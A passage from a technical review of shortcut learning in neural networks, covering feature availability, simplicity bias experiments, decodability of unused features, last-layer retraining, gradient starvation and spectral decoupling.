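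The order was the same in both networks, but accuracy depended on which layer the classifier read, and it fell through AlexNet's later, fully connected layers. In a second set of images, where chance accuracy was 4.3%, classifiers decoded shape and texture with more than 60% accuracy from AlexNet's last convolutional layer but only about 25% from a late layer of ResNet-50. How decodable a feature is therefore depends on the network's design, the layer and the data.

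In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) use *availability* for the factors that make a network more likely to use a feature than its predictiveness alone justifies. An available feature is easy for a network to extract from the input. To study availability, they generated artificial examples from two hidden numbers, one for the shortcut and one for the intended feature. They multiplied each number by its own random vector of 100 values and added the two results to form the input.

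Two settings control availability. *Amplification* multiplies a feature's values, which represents making the feature larger or repeating it across the input. *Nesting* is the number of random network layers a feature passes through before it joins the input. A learner must undo those layers to recover the feature.

When both features were right 90% of the time, networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on a shortcut even when it was less accurate than the intended feature. In one such case, the shortcut was right 85% of the time and was amplified 64 times as much as the intended feature. The two features together carry more information than either alone, so even the statistically best classifier makes some use of the shortcut. Hermann and colleagues counted only reliance beyond that level as bias. The bias was larger in deeper networks and much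 smaller in networks without a nonlinear function such as the ReLU.

They also analyze very wide two-layer networks theoretically. In a linear network, amplification has no effect on which feature the network is more sensitive to. A ReLU network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product *a* × μ, where *a* is the feature's amplification and μ is the distance between its average value and the line dividing the classes. The proof uses several approximations, and the difference appears only in the ninth derivative of their sensitivity measure, so the proof is better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size.

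Hermann and colleagues varied the number of pixels a feature covers in an image. They drew a circle and a square whose colors each predicted the label, and a ResNet18 relied more on the larger object even when its color predicted the label less accurately. In images made from the Waterbirds data, accuracy on birds with the wrong background rose when they enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background or removed the background's color.

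### Three hard cases

Suppose each input is a string of 100 random binary digits, and the label is 1 if an odd number of a particular 40 of them are 1s. This kind of rule is called *parity*. A program for it is short, since it only has to add up the 40 digits and check whether the sum is odd. Specifying which 40 digits to use takes about 94 bits, because there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ possible choices. The rule is also simple by Morwani and colleagues' definition, because it depends on a single sum. But the label flips each time the sum rises by one, so the rule is a slab feature with 41 bands, and separating the labels along that sum takes 40 cuts.

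Parity is very hard for a network to learn by gradient descent. A guess with 39 of the 40 right digits predicts the label no better than a coin toss, so the network can't tell from its errors that the guess is close. A learner that could test every set of 40 digits would need only about 100 examples, because each one rules out about half of the remaining sets. Slab features belong to a class of periodic functions, and Shah and colleagues note that earlier work showed gradient methods failing on this class when there are many bands. Shah and colleagues used five and seven bands, which networks learn quickly.

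Prequential coding can't measure a feature unless the network converges. On parity, for example, a network that never learns the rule spends 1 bit on every label, so its learning curve is flat and the area above the final level is zero. Zero is a reasonable description length for a network that only guesses, but not for the parity rule. Marty and colleagues require enough examples for the network to converge.

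The second case is a faint mark in the corner of every photograph of a water bird. "Mark in the corner, water bird" is about as short as "water behind, water bird", and one cut separates the two classes, but the mark has little amplification. If the mark were right 99% of the time and the background 95%, the formula from Hermann and colleagues implies that a ReLU network would be more sensitive to the background once the mark's amplification fell below about 71% of the background's. The network would then favor the less accurate rule, even though the two rules are about equally short.

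A feature can be easy to learn even if it covers very little of an image. Hermann and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks classified images by single telltale pixels. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) describes "unlearnable examples", which are images with added noise designed to minimize the training error. Networks trained on these images do very poorly on test data, and the usual explanation is that the noise acts as an easily learned shortcut. The number of pixels a feature covers is therefore only one part of its availability, and appearing in the same place every time may be another.

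The third case comes from Marty and colleagues' experiments, in which a network has to classify handwritten digits as below 5 or at least 5. As with the two photo archives, the link between the shortcut (here the digit's color) and the label is reversed between two environments. Each environment has its own bank of random watermarks, which play the same role as the camera traces. A watermark is a column of 32 pixels, each on or off, at the right edge of the image.

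No rule connects the watermarks in a bank, so a learner has to memorize them. Writing out a bank of 50 takes 1,600 bits. Marty and colleagues controlled the feature's complexity by varying the number of watermarks per bank from 1 to 100. The count of straight pieces also rises with bank size, because a single cut can almost always separate two banks of two random watermarks but almost never two banks of fifty.

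Even this length depends on what the receiver already has. The receiver holds all the images and can see the 100 watermarks in them, so the sender needs only about 96 bits to state which watermarks belong to which bank.

### Whether "simple" only means "learned quickly"

Marty and colleagues write that a simple model is one that a network learns quickly, from few examples. Under this definition, step 2 means that shortcuts are often rules that networks learn from few examples, and step 3 means that networks favor such rules. A critic could object that the argument is circular, because it reduces to the claim that networks learn first what they learn first.

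A measure avoids this objection if researchers can determine its value before training the network whose choice it is meant to explain. Program length meets this condition in principle, although nobody can compute it exactly. The number of straight pieces follows from the data, and experimenters set amplification and nesting. Measuring decodability requires training a classifier, but researchers can do this while the network itself is still untrained.

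Scimeca and colleagues obtained their weight counts by training networks on one cue at a time, so the networks could have preferred the cues in a different order when all were present together. Prequential code length is also measured on each feature alone. Marty and colleagues used these measurements to calculate the data sizes at which networks would switch features, and the results closely matched the sizes they observed, though the method did not guarantee this.

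"Quickly" also refers here to the number of examples, not the number of training steps, since Marty and colleagues trained each network until it stopped improving. A rule that needs few examples might still need many steps. The circularity objection is therefore too strong, but it is partly right. If a network relies on color because it learns color from fewer examples, prequential coding still can't explain why color needs fewer examples.

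Effective degree describes the function a trained network computes, so it can show that the network learned something simple but can't predict before training which feature the network will use. To compare two features, a researcher would have to train a separate network on each.

Explanations based on availability can be circular too. In the bird photographs, Hermann and colleagues found that networks used the background more than its predictiveness justified, and concluded that the background was more available. If availability is whatever accounts for the extra reliance, it can't also explain that reliance. Their experiments removing patches or color from the background are better evidence, because they chose those changes before training and the networks' reliance on the background fell.

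The choice of measure also affects which step of the argument is in doubt. If "simple" means having a short program, step 2 is a substantial claim about features that is often plausible, but parity is a counterexample to step 3. If it means having a short prequential code, step 3 is much easier to defend, but step 2 has to be checked separately for each kind of network. An argument that uses program length in step 2 and prequential code length in step 3 is invalid because it uses "simple" in two different senses.

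### Short in which language

Even a simplicity measure that is fixed before training depends on the language used to describe the features. Step 2 seemed obvious because "water behind, water bird" is shorter than an account of bills, feet and feathers, but that comparison uses a single word for water and spells out the bird. If we use the word "duck" for the bird, "duck, water bird" is shorter still. In a language that can refer only to pixels, both rules would need spelling out. The background rule would probably still be shorter, since a patch of blue texture takes less description than a bird's anatomy, but this is a guess about pixel programs and doesn't follow from the English sentences.

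The constant that limits the difference between two general-purpose programming languages, A and B, comes from a theorem. For every object *x*,

K_A(*x*) ≤ K_B(*x*) + c.

The constant c is the length of an interpreter for B written in A. Putting the interpreter in front of a program in B gives a program that runs in A. The interpreter is the same for every program, so c doesn't depend on *x*.

The two bird rules differ by only 1,960 bits, so with a 10,000-bit interpreter the theorem allows the gap to vanish or reverse in another language. A language that only narrows the gap still lowers the crossover, by about 4,860 examples for every 1,000 bits. A general-purpose language could include a built-in instruction for recognizing water birds, which would make the intended rule about as short as the shortcut.

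The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the general point in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) with an invented word, "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" give different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date.

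"Green" seems simpler than "grue", which describes things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise, because only the definition of "grue" mentions a date. Goodman replied with a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need the date to define "green", as grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise. Definition length can therefore rank "green" and "grue" only after we choose a vocabulary.

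A shortcut that never fails in training fits the data as well as the intended rule does. Preferring the shorter description would select one of them, but which description is shorter depends on the language they are written in.

One reply is that a network's own "language" isn't arbitrary, because its design, starting weights and training method determine which rules it can learn easily. But the more closely the code used to measure simplicity is based on the learner, the easier it is to call the explanation circular. A code chosen independently of the learner avoids that objection, but gives less reason to expect the learner to favor features that are simple in that code.

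In practice, common image networks seem to have similar preferences. Scimeca and colleagues found that three different designs all preferred color, and Hermann and Lampinen found the same order of decodability in two designs. But in Hermann and colleagues' experiments, linear networks were much less biased toward amplified features than nonlinear ones, so changing only the function inside each unit can alter which features are simple for a network.

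Training on other material first also changes the language, which is why Marty and colleagues expect a pretrained network to learn the intended rule sooner. They did not test this, because their networks started from random weights. If pretraining cut the bird rule from 2,000 bits to 300 and left the background rule at 40, the crossover would fall from about 9,530 examples to about 1,260, and the 4,795 bird photographs would be more than enough to favor the bird rule. Pretraining could also shorten the background rule, but by at most 40 bits.

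The same change could also shorten the descriptions of complicated cues. If pretraining cut the camera-reading rule from 12,000 bits to 2,000, that rule would replace the bird rule as the shortest description at about 48,000 examples instead of 283,000. The intended rule would then both become and stop being the shortest description sooner. Availability still matters after pretraining, since Hermann and colleagues found that their changes to the background also altered the choices of networks pretrained on ImageNet.

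## Experiments in which networks rely on the simplest feature alone

Shah and colleagues trained networks on data containing several predictive features of different complexity and found that the networks used only the simplest one. Later work has narrowed that finding, mainly by showing that a network often computes a feature in its inner layers without using it in its answers.

### One simple feature against 249 complex ones

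Each example in Shah and colleagues' artificial data is a list of 50 numbers, and each number is a feature. In the basic version, the first is the one-cut feature described earlier, and the other 49 are slab features with five bands. Any one of the 50 features is enough to predict every label. Before training, they apply a random rotation to the data, so no input to the network corresponds to a single feature.

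They then test which features the trained network relies on. In the test examples, they replace one feature's values with values from other examples picked at random, leaving the other features unchanged. This removes any link between that feature and the label. If the network's accuracy falls to chance, it depended on that feature, and if its outputs stay the same, it ignored the feature.

Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all relied on the simple feature alone. Randomizing it reduced them to guessing, while randomizing all 49 slab features at once left their accuracy unchanged and the sizes of their outputs almost the same. Shah and colleagues then raised the number of complex features to 249, still with one simple feature, and trained a network with 2,000 hidden units, which also relied only on the simple feature.

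Networks were able to learn the slab features, since they reached 100% accuracy on them when Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature and kept the number of examples the same. In another dataset, with one five-slab feature and 49 seven-slab features, networks used only the five-slab feature. They had ignored that kind of feature in the first dataset, so whether they used it depended on how simple it was relative to the alternatives.

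Changing the optimizer, the size of the starting weights or the penalty on large weights made no difference. Neither did replacing the ReLU with any of three other standard activation functions. This is evidence against Teney and colleagues' view that the preference for simple functions comes from the ReLU, though they may have tried activation functions that differ more from it.

An ideal compressor would also ignore the slab features here, because the simple feature already gives every label and a second feature would lengthen the description without saving any bits. But a network that uses one feature fails when that feature changes, whereas a classifier that combined all the features would give the right answer even after an adversary had altered several of them. Shah and colleagues searched for a single small change that would fool a network on most inputs, and more than 99% of the change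 they found fell on the simplest feature.

### A proof for one hidden layer

Shah and colleagues also prove that this happens in a simplified case. The first number in each example equals the label, +1 or −1. The second is a slab feature with three bands, which is 0 for every negative example and +1 or −1 with equal probability for a positive one. The rest are random noise. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and small random starting weights.

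According to the theorem, after a small number of training steps the network makes almost no errors on new examples, and its weights on the simple feature are larger than its weights on the slab feature by a factor of at least about √*d*, where *d* is the length of the list. With 10,000 numbers per example, that factor is roughly 100. The result holds with high probability for any number of hidden units up to a limit that grows with *d*.

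The proof tracks how much each training step changes each weight. The simple feature always agrees with the label, so every step moves its weights in the same direction by about the same amount. Among the positive examples, the slab feature is positive as often as it is negative, so the updates to its weights almost cancel. The remaining update is proportional to the slab weight itself, which starts out tiny. By the time the simple feature classifies the examples correctly, the slab weights have hardly moved.

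The theorem covers only a short stretch of training, in which the network sees each example once, so it doesn't rule out that the slab weights grow later. The experiments ran for much longer and suggest that the weights don't grow.

### Digits joined to cars and trucks

To test image networks, Shah and colleagues placed a handwritten digit above a small color photograph. Every image in one class pairs a 0 with a car, and every image in the other pairs a 1 with a truck. They trained the networks on 50,000 images and tested them on 10,000.

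Shah and colleagues trained four standard image networks, including ResNet50, on images that each combined a digit with a photograph of a car or truck. The networks classified the test images almost perfectly. Shuffling the digits among the images reduced the networks to chance, but shuffling the vehicles did not affect their accuracy. The vehicles were still informative, since GoogLeNet, one of the four, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone. The shuffling results were the same with other digits, or with airplanes and ships in place of cars and trucks.

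The digit in these images always predicts the label, while the vehicle allows only about 95% accuracy, so a compressor would favor the digit even if it were not simpler. A harder test of the compression argument would use a simple feature that is less predictive than the complex ones.

### When the simple feature is less accurate

For this test, Shah and colleagues used the noisy version of the one-cut feature, which is uninformative for 10% of the examples and so can predict at most 95% of the labels. The other 49 features, now with seven bands each, still predicted every label. The training set had 40,000 examples, and networks trained on the slab features alone reached about 100% accuracy on new data.

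With the noisy feature present, networks of six different sizes reached test accuracies between 94.0% and 94.9%. Randomizing that feature lowered their accuracy to about 50%. These were the best networks from a search over 180 combinations of training settings, with up to 10 million updates each. Their training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, so they had memorized most of the labels that the noisy feature could not predict. Any one of 49 other features would have predicted all of those labels.

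Relying on the noisy feature alone is hard to reconcile with minimizing program length. A rule based on that feature has to guess on the 4,000 uninformative examples, and correcting the guesses takes one bit per example, or 4,000 bits in total. A seven-band rule based on the slab feature needs no corrections. Both rules have to specify a direction in the rotated data, but the seven-band rule has to specify six cuts instead of one. At ten bits per cut, that adds 50 bits, so a compressor would prefer the seven-band rule after about 500 examples. Even if the seven-band rule took 500 extra bits, it would still give a much shorter total description with 40,000 examples.

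The prequential measure that Marty and colleagues use could give a different answer, because it counts 1 bit per label while a network can only guess. If a network needed more than about 4,000 examples before it could predict anything from the slab features, the noisy feature would give the shorter code for these data. Networks learned the slab features from 40,000 examples, but the experiment doesn't show how few would have been enough. The result therefore counts against step 3 of the compression argument if "short" means a short program, but leaves that step open if "short" means learnable from few examples.

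### Attempts to cure it

Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks, called an *ensemble*, often improves accuracy. Shah and colleagues tested this on a version of the data in which the simple feature alone allowed at most 75% accuracy. Single networks reached 75%, and so did ensembles of three, five and ten, because every network relied on the same feature and made the same mistakes. On data with many equally complex features, different networks relied on different features, and an ensemble of ten improved accuracy by about 20%.

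In *adversarial training*, a network trains on examples with small changes chosen to make it fail. On the digit and vehicle images, this raised accuracy on altered images from about zero to at least 98%, but the networks still ignored the vehicles. On artificial data with ten five-band and ten seven-band features, adversarially trained networks used several of the five-band features and none of the seven-band ones. When the changes were large enough to make the five-band features unreliable, training failed and accuracy fell to 50%.

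Pretraining the network worked better. Shah and colleagues first trained a network on slab features alone, then continued its training on data that included the simple feature. The resulting network used both kinds of feature. But when they mixed the pretrained weights with an equal or larger share of random weights, the trained network went back to using only the simple feature. These results give some support to Marty and colleagues' expectation that earlier training on other material makes an intended rule easier to reach. The advantage can easily disappear, though, since even the fully pretrained network came to rely partly on the simple feature.

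### Color over shape, and shape over texture

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen examined both what a network's inner layers contain and what its answers depend on. They applied the decodability test described earlier to trained networks.

Each image shows one of ten shapes with one of ten textures in one of ten colors. In one experiment, two features always went together, so that, for example, every triangle was red, and either feature predicted the label. The networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, mainly kept the feature that had been more decodable before training. When color and shape were linked, color was almost perfectly decodable after training and shape much less so. When shape and texture were linked, shape was more decodable. In AlexNet, the other feature sometimes became less decodable than it had been in the untrained network, so training had removed some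 information about a feature that predicted every label.

They then linked the features only partly, so that one predicted the label perfectly and the other agreed with it some of the time. Training generally left the weaker feature as decodable as before or less so. This loss was about the same whether the weaker feature was barely or strongly linked to the label. The weaker feature became slightly more decodable only when the two features matched about 90% of the time.

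In another experiment, Hermann and Lampinen paired an easy feature with a harder one. Each input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. The first half held the easy feature, which a single weighted sum can extract. The second half held a feature based on *XOR*, an operation that gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 and that no single weighted sum can compute. They kept the XOR feature's agreement with the label at 90% and varied the easy feature's agreement from 50% to 100%.

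When the easy feature was a poor predictor, the network relied on the XOR feature. As the easy feature became more accurate, the network switched to it before the two were equally accurate, and had already done so by the time the easy feature was right 80% of the time.

The preference for the less accurate feature resembles Shah and colleagues' noisy case, but it is much weaker evidence against compression because there were only 256 training examples. Encoding each label takes about 0.72 bits given the easy feature, which is right 80% of the time, and about 0.47 bits given the XOR feature, which is right 90% of the time. The XOR feature would therefore save about 65 bits over the training set. If describing it took over 65 bits more than describing the easy feature, an ideal compressor would also have chosen the easy feature.

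### Proofs for more general data

Morwani and colleagues extended the theorem to a much wider class of data. They assume that the features are independent given the label and that exactly one of them separates the classes with a single cut. There can be any number of other features, and the classes can be arranged along them in many ways. For an extremely wide network with one hidden layer, they prove that if training converges, the final network depends only on the single-cut feature.

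This result covers the end of training, which the earlier theorem did not, but it has its own conditions. The gap between the classes on the simple feature must be wide compared with the spacing of the bands on the other features, and the starting weights must be of a size that lets the hidden units change a good deal during training. For networks whose hidden units barely change, the paper proves a similar result only for one special dataset.

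Both theorems need a feature that a single cut can separate. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) drop that requirement in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*. They show that when a two-layer network starts from very small weights, each hidden unit early in training either turns toward one of a few directions that the data determine or grows so slowly that it has almost no effect on the output. Adding more hidden units doesn't add more directions.

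For the later stages, Tsoy and Konstantinov need a dataset whose examples form four clusters in an XOR pattern. The two positive clusters lie opposite each other on one axis and the two negative clusters on another, so no linear boundary separates the two classes. They conclude that a large network trained indefinitely on this data keeps only the four cluster directions. This conclusion depends on an assumption about how a network with four hidden units behaves, which they support with simulations and partial proofs.

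Their theorems concern how many directions a network uses. The four-cluster data contain no shortcut that competes with an intended rule, so the proof doesn't show which of two competing features a network would use. Together, the proofs make it unlikely that Shah and colleagues' result is an artifact of their data, but they all describe networks with one hidden layer.

### Features that a network computes but doesn't use

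Shuffling a feature shows whether the network's answers depend on it. If the answers don't change, the network may not represent the feature at all, or it may compute the feature in its inner layers and give it almost no weight in the last one. In the second case, a small repair may be enough to make the network use the feature.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found many cases in which the network had learned the intended feature. They trained ResNet-50 on versions of the bird photographs that differed in the share of birds on a matching background, then tested each network on ordinary photographs and on photographs with the background replaced by plain grey.

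| Training photographs | Worst-group accuracy, normal backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% on the matching background | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% on the matching background | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% on the matching background | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

A network that had never seen a bird on the wrong background could tell the birds apart almost as well as one trained without backgrounds. It did badly on normal photographs because it gave the background more weight than the bird. Its score of 38.4% was still well above the zero that a network using only the background would get, so it relied heavily but not exclusively on the shortcut.

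These networks had already been trained on ImageNet, which may account for much of their ability to recognize birds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained networks from random weights on images like those Shah and colleagues used. The top half showed a 0 or a 1, and the bottom half showed a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. When the top digit always matched the label in training, accuracy on the worst combination of top and bottom images was 0% for all three kinds of bottom image, in agreement with Shah and colleagues.

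They then trained a simple classifier on the activity of the networks' last convolutional layer, using a small set of images in which the top half no longer predicted the label. On the digit and clothing images, this classifier predicted the label from the bottom half with high accuracy, even though the original networks had ignored that half completely. It was much less accurate on the cars and trucks, the hardest case they tested.

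When the top digit predicted the label correctly in only 99% or 95% of training examples, the classifier recovered the bottom half almost as well as a network trained on that half alone, even when the bottom showed cars and trucks. One exception in a hundred was enough for the networks to learn the intended feature. This matches the earlier calculation, in which a shortcut that is occasionally wrong is very different from one that is never wrong.

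This result seems to conflict with Shah and colleagues' noisy case, where the networks did not use the slab features even though the simple feature failed for many examples. One possible reason is that the simple feature is close to zero for the difficult examples in the noisy case, so it indicates neither class, whereas a 0 above a truck indicates the wrong one. Another is that Shah and colleagues tested only the networks' outputs, so the networks may have represented the slab features internally.

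Kirichenko and colleagues turned their finding into a method called *deep feature reweighting*, which retrains only the last layer of the trained network on a small set of examples in which the shortcut and the label are unrelated. On standard tests of robustness to shortcuts, it matched or beat methods that use much more computation. Collecting the examples still requires knowing what the shortcut is.

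The method also complicates step 2 of the compression argument. If the inner layers already compute the bird's features, stating the intended rule takes only the bits needed to specify new last-layer weights. The length of a full description of bills and feathers then can't easily explain why the network prefers the background, because the network has already learned most of that description.

Other experiments found the intended feature largely missing. In Hermann and Lampinen's XOR experiment, the hard feature could be reliably decoded only when the network was using it, and more powerful classifiers were little better at decoding it. Tsoy and Konstantinov trained a ResNet-18 on images that paired each of ten digits with its own class of photograph. A classifier retrained on the network's last-layer activity identified the photograph's class with at most about 45% accuracy, compared with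 10% by chance. A ResNet-18 trained on the photographs alone reached about 90%.

With one setting of the classifier, that accuracy also fell by about 8 percentage points between the 64th and 256th passes through the training data, which could mean that longer training erased part of what the network had learned about the photographs. The drop did not appear with another setting, so it is less certain than the 45% ceiling.

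Retraining the last layer can't recover a feature that the earlier layers don't represent. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied last-layer retraining to medical data and found that it could improve accuracy in the worst group, but the retrained networks were still susceptible to shortcuts.

Features are partly decodable even before training, so being able to decode one afterward doesn't prove that training taught the network anything. A comparison with a network trained on the intended feature alone is more informative. In the bird photographs, the intended feature was almost as decodable as in that comparison network, but in Tsoy and Konstantinov's images it was much less decodable.

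### Natural images and language models

Shah and colleagues could shuffle one feature at a time because they had built the data. Nobody can do this directly with ordinary photographs, where color, shape and texture are mixed in the same pixels. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) similarly argues that earlier measures of simplicity bias depend on carefully controlled datasets, and proposes a measure based on frequency instead.

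Morwani and colleagues let the network define its own features. They used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet to convert each photograph into 2,048 numbers, then trained a small network to classify the photographs from those numbers. For the bird photographs, the small network's answers depended on only three weighted sums of the 2,048 numbers. When they kept those three sums from one photograph and took everything else from another, accuracy fell only from 91.9% to 91.5%. A second network trained on what was left over still reached high accuracy, so the first had ignored useful information.

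This shows that the final network uses little of its input, but not that it uses the simplest feature in the photograph, because three weighted sums of a pretrained network's outputs could describe the background, the bird or a mixture of the two.

Morwani and colleagues trained a second network only on the information that the first one had ignored. When they trained two networks independently on the bird photographs, the less accurate network also made about 97% of the more accurate one's mistakes. Training the second network on the ignored information reduced this overlap to about 85% and made the ensemble of the two more robust to random noise in the inputs.

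*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) examines collections of real images in which texture identifies the class, such as pictures of textiles. Low-frequency patterns in an image form broad areas of light and dark, while high-frequency patterns form fine detail. The high-frequency patterns predicted the class better in these collections, yet the networks learned from a few low-frequency ones. Removing those low frequencies from the training images made the networks learn from many high-frequency patterns instead.

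The networks could therefore learn the more predictive patterns but didn't while simpler ones were available, as with Shah and colleagues' slab features. But a band of frequencies is much less clearly a single feature than a slab is, since one frequency may contribute to many properties people would call features.

Changing the training method can also bring out a neglected feature. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) trained networks on the digit and vehicle images over several rounds, using a method based on how a network's weight matrices change during training. Networks from the later rounds held substantially more information about the vehicles in their middle layers than networks from the early rounds. So the networks can represent the vehicles, and they usually neglect them because of how they are trained.

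The evidence is less direct for language models. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the models that could see all their written working seem to have relied on a shortcut, but this doesn't show that they ignored other features. Kirichenko and colleagues report that retraining the last layer also works well on language datasets with known shortcuts, which suggests that those networks had computed the intended feature too.

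Yunis tried several ways of training groups of language models to learn different features from one another. None of these groups predicted unfamiliar text better than groups of independently trained models, although one of the methods had helped with images. Perhaps ordinary language models neglect fewer useful features than image networks do, since predicting varied text requires many features. The methods may also have failed to find the neglected features.

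## How the feature learned first stops the others from being learned

A network can ignore a useful feature because it learned another one earlier in training. When the first feature already classifies the examples correctly, the other loses its training signal, an effect called *gradient starvation*. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) argue in *Gradient Starvation* that this effect is a leading cause of unbalanced feature learning in networks trained with cross-entropy. Their argument is based on the slope of the loss, not on description length.

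### The pull of a single example

Suppose a network sorts the bird photographs by giving each one a number, positive for "water bird" and negative for "land bird". The *margin* m of a photograph is that number for a water bird, and the number with its sign reversed for a land bird. It is positive when the network is right, and it grows with the network's confidence. The cross-entropy loss is the natural logarithm of 1 + e^(−m). How strongly a photograph pulls on the weights depends on how steeply this loss falls as m rises, which is

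1 / (1 + e^m).

The pull equals the probability that the network gives to the wrong label. It is 0.5 at m = 0, where the network is guessing, and 0.12 at m = 2. At m = 5 the network gives the true label a probability of 99.3%, and the pull is 0.0067, about 75 times smaller than at m = 0.

The same factor scales the updates to the weights for every feature in a photograph. Training on a photograph of a duck on a lake changes both the weights that respond to water and those that respond to ducks. Once the water alone has brought the margin to 5, the photograph changes the duck weights about 1/75 as much as it did at first, although the duck is as informative as before.

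When one feature is somewhat stronger than another, a classifier can come to rely on it much more. Suppose a classifier has only two inputs, one for the background and one for the bird, and both always agree with the label, but the background input is three times as large. Each training step then moves the background's weight three times as far, and each unit of that weight also adds three times as much to the margin. If both weights start at zero, the background contributes nine times as much as the bird. When the margin reaches 5, the background supplies 4.5 of it and the bird 0.5, whereas the bird would have had to supply all 5 if there were no background input.

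### What the exceptions leave

A shortcut that is sometimes wrong uses up less of the signal. Suppose a network classifies photographs by background alone, and the background indicates the right class in 95% of them. Those photographs push the background's weights up, and the exceptions push them down. The two balance when the network gives the class the background indicates a probability of 0.95, a margin of about 2.94.

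At that point each matching photograph has a pull of 0.05 and each exception a pull of 0.95. Both kinds push the bird's weights in the same direction, so the average pull toward the bird is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095. That is 19% of what it was at the start, and the exceptions, one photograph in twenty, supply half of it. The same calculation for other shortcuts gives:

| Share of examples on which the shortcut is right | Signal left for the intended feature |
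|---|---|
| 90% | 36% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 99% | 4% |
| 99.9% | 0.4% |

If the shortcut is never wrong, no training example limits the margin, so it keeps growing and the signal keeps shrinking toward zero. This fits the result of Kirichenko and colleagues, whose networks learned the lower half of an image once the upper half was wrong in 1% of training examples. A signal of 4% is weak, but its effect can add up over many steps if it doesn't fade.

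The pressure to learn other features does fade if the network memorizes the examples that the shortcut gets wrong. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, studied a simple task in which one feature predicted every label and a shortcut, scaled up to have a larger effect on training, predicted most of them. The trained models depended more on the shortcut and overfitted the examples on which it failed. The training loss was about 10⁻⁹, so training had not stalled. Puli and colleagues attribute this to cross-entropy training's known tendency to favor the classifier with the largest margin for the size of its weights. A scaled-up shortcut adds a lot of margin for a small weight.

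Memorization can also stop a feature from being learned when there is no shortcut. *Grokking as Structural Inference* (2026) examines transformers, the networks behind most language models. Their later layers can memorize the training answers faster than the attention layers, which select the relevant parts of the input, can learn the task's structure. The paper proves that the gradient reaching the attention layers is at most proportional to the square root of the loss. If memorizing cuts the loss from 0.69 to 0.0067, this limit falls about tenfold. The limit also rises with how sharply the later layers respond to their input, so it falls by less if they respond more sharply as they memorize.

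### A definition and a theorem

Pezeshki and colleagues define features from the network rather than from the pictures. They assume a network so wide that its output stays a nearly linear function of its weights throughout training. This lets them tabulate how much each weight affects the output for each training example, then split the table into independent directions, which are the features, each with a strength *s*. The network's *response* z to a feature measures how far its margins follow that direction.

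Feature *i* starves feature *j* if making *i* stronger lowers the final response to *j*:

dz_j\* / d(s_i²) < 0.

The asterisk marks the value at the end of training. Cross-entropy alone has no end point here, because a larger margin always lowers the loss a little, so the training objective also includes *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights.

The classifier with two inputs illustrates the inequality. With a weight-decay coefficient of 0.01 and a bird input of size 1, the bird contributes 3.36 to the final margin when there is no background, 1.96 when the background is equally strong, and 0.52 when the background is three times as strong. This example is looser than the definition, which would count two inputs that always move together as a single feature.

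The theorem covers two features in a linearized network with two classes. Each feature belongs mainly to its own group of examples but also appears slightly in the other group. The stronger feature starves the weaker one. This effect requires the overlap, because without it the network's response to each feature depends only on that feature's own strength. The proof assumes a small overlap and uses several approximations, so it establishes the direction of the effect but not its size. Pezeshki and colleagues argue that the same reasoning applies to any pair among many features, and they rely on experiments for ordinary networks.

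They also explain that earlier theory missed the effect because most of it used squared-error loss, under which the directions of a linearized network develop independently. With cross-entropy they interact, because how strongly an example affects training depends on its whole margin, which every direction adds to. Squared error wouldn't help the two-input classifier learn the bird, though, because the error still disappears once the background gives the right answer, and the background still contributes nine times as much as the bird.

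### Two moons and a penalty on the outputs

Their simplest experiment uses points on a plane that form two crescents, one for each class. They trained a network with 500 hidden units on two versions of the data. In one version, no straight line separates the crescents, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. In the other, they shifted the crescents slightly so that a straight line could just separate them, with a gap of 0.1.

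The network learned a worse boundary on the easier data. It separated the classes along the horizontal axis, ignored the vertical one and put the boundary very close to the points. Longer training, weight decay and other standard regularizers did not change this, nor did a different optimizer, architecture or coordinate system.

Their remedy, *spectral decoupling*, replaces weight decay with a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the network's squared outputs. In the linearized theory, each example's pull then develops independently of the others, however much the features overlap. Each example has a target margin, where its pull equals λ times the margin. For λ = 0.01, this margin is 3.36 and the pull is still 0.034. The penalty pushes back examples that a strong feature would drive far beyond the target, which encourages the network to use other features to bring all the examples to the same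 margin.

This reasoning also implies a limit. A shortcut that gave every example the same margin could reach the preferred value alone, leaving no signal for the bird. The penalty should therefore help most when the shortcut fits some examples better than others, as in these tests:

| Test | Ordinary training | Spectral decoupling |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs), normal test images | 92.8% | 92.9% |
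| CIFAR-10, images altered to fool the network | 30.1% | 67.7% |
| Colored digits, color misleading in the test | 23.7% | 68.4% |
| Hair color in celebrity photographs, average | 94.6% | 91.6% |
| Hair color in celebrity photographs, worst group | 40.4% | 83.2% |

In the colored-digit task, the network has to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. A quarter of the labels are wrong, so the shape of the digit can predict at most 75% of them. Color agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other and only 10% in the test environment. Spectral decoupling did about as well as two methods that need to know which environment each image came from, without using that information.

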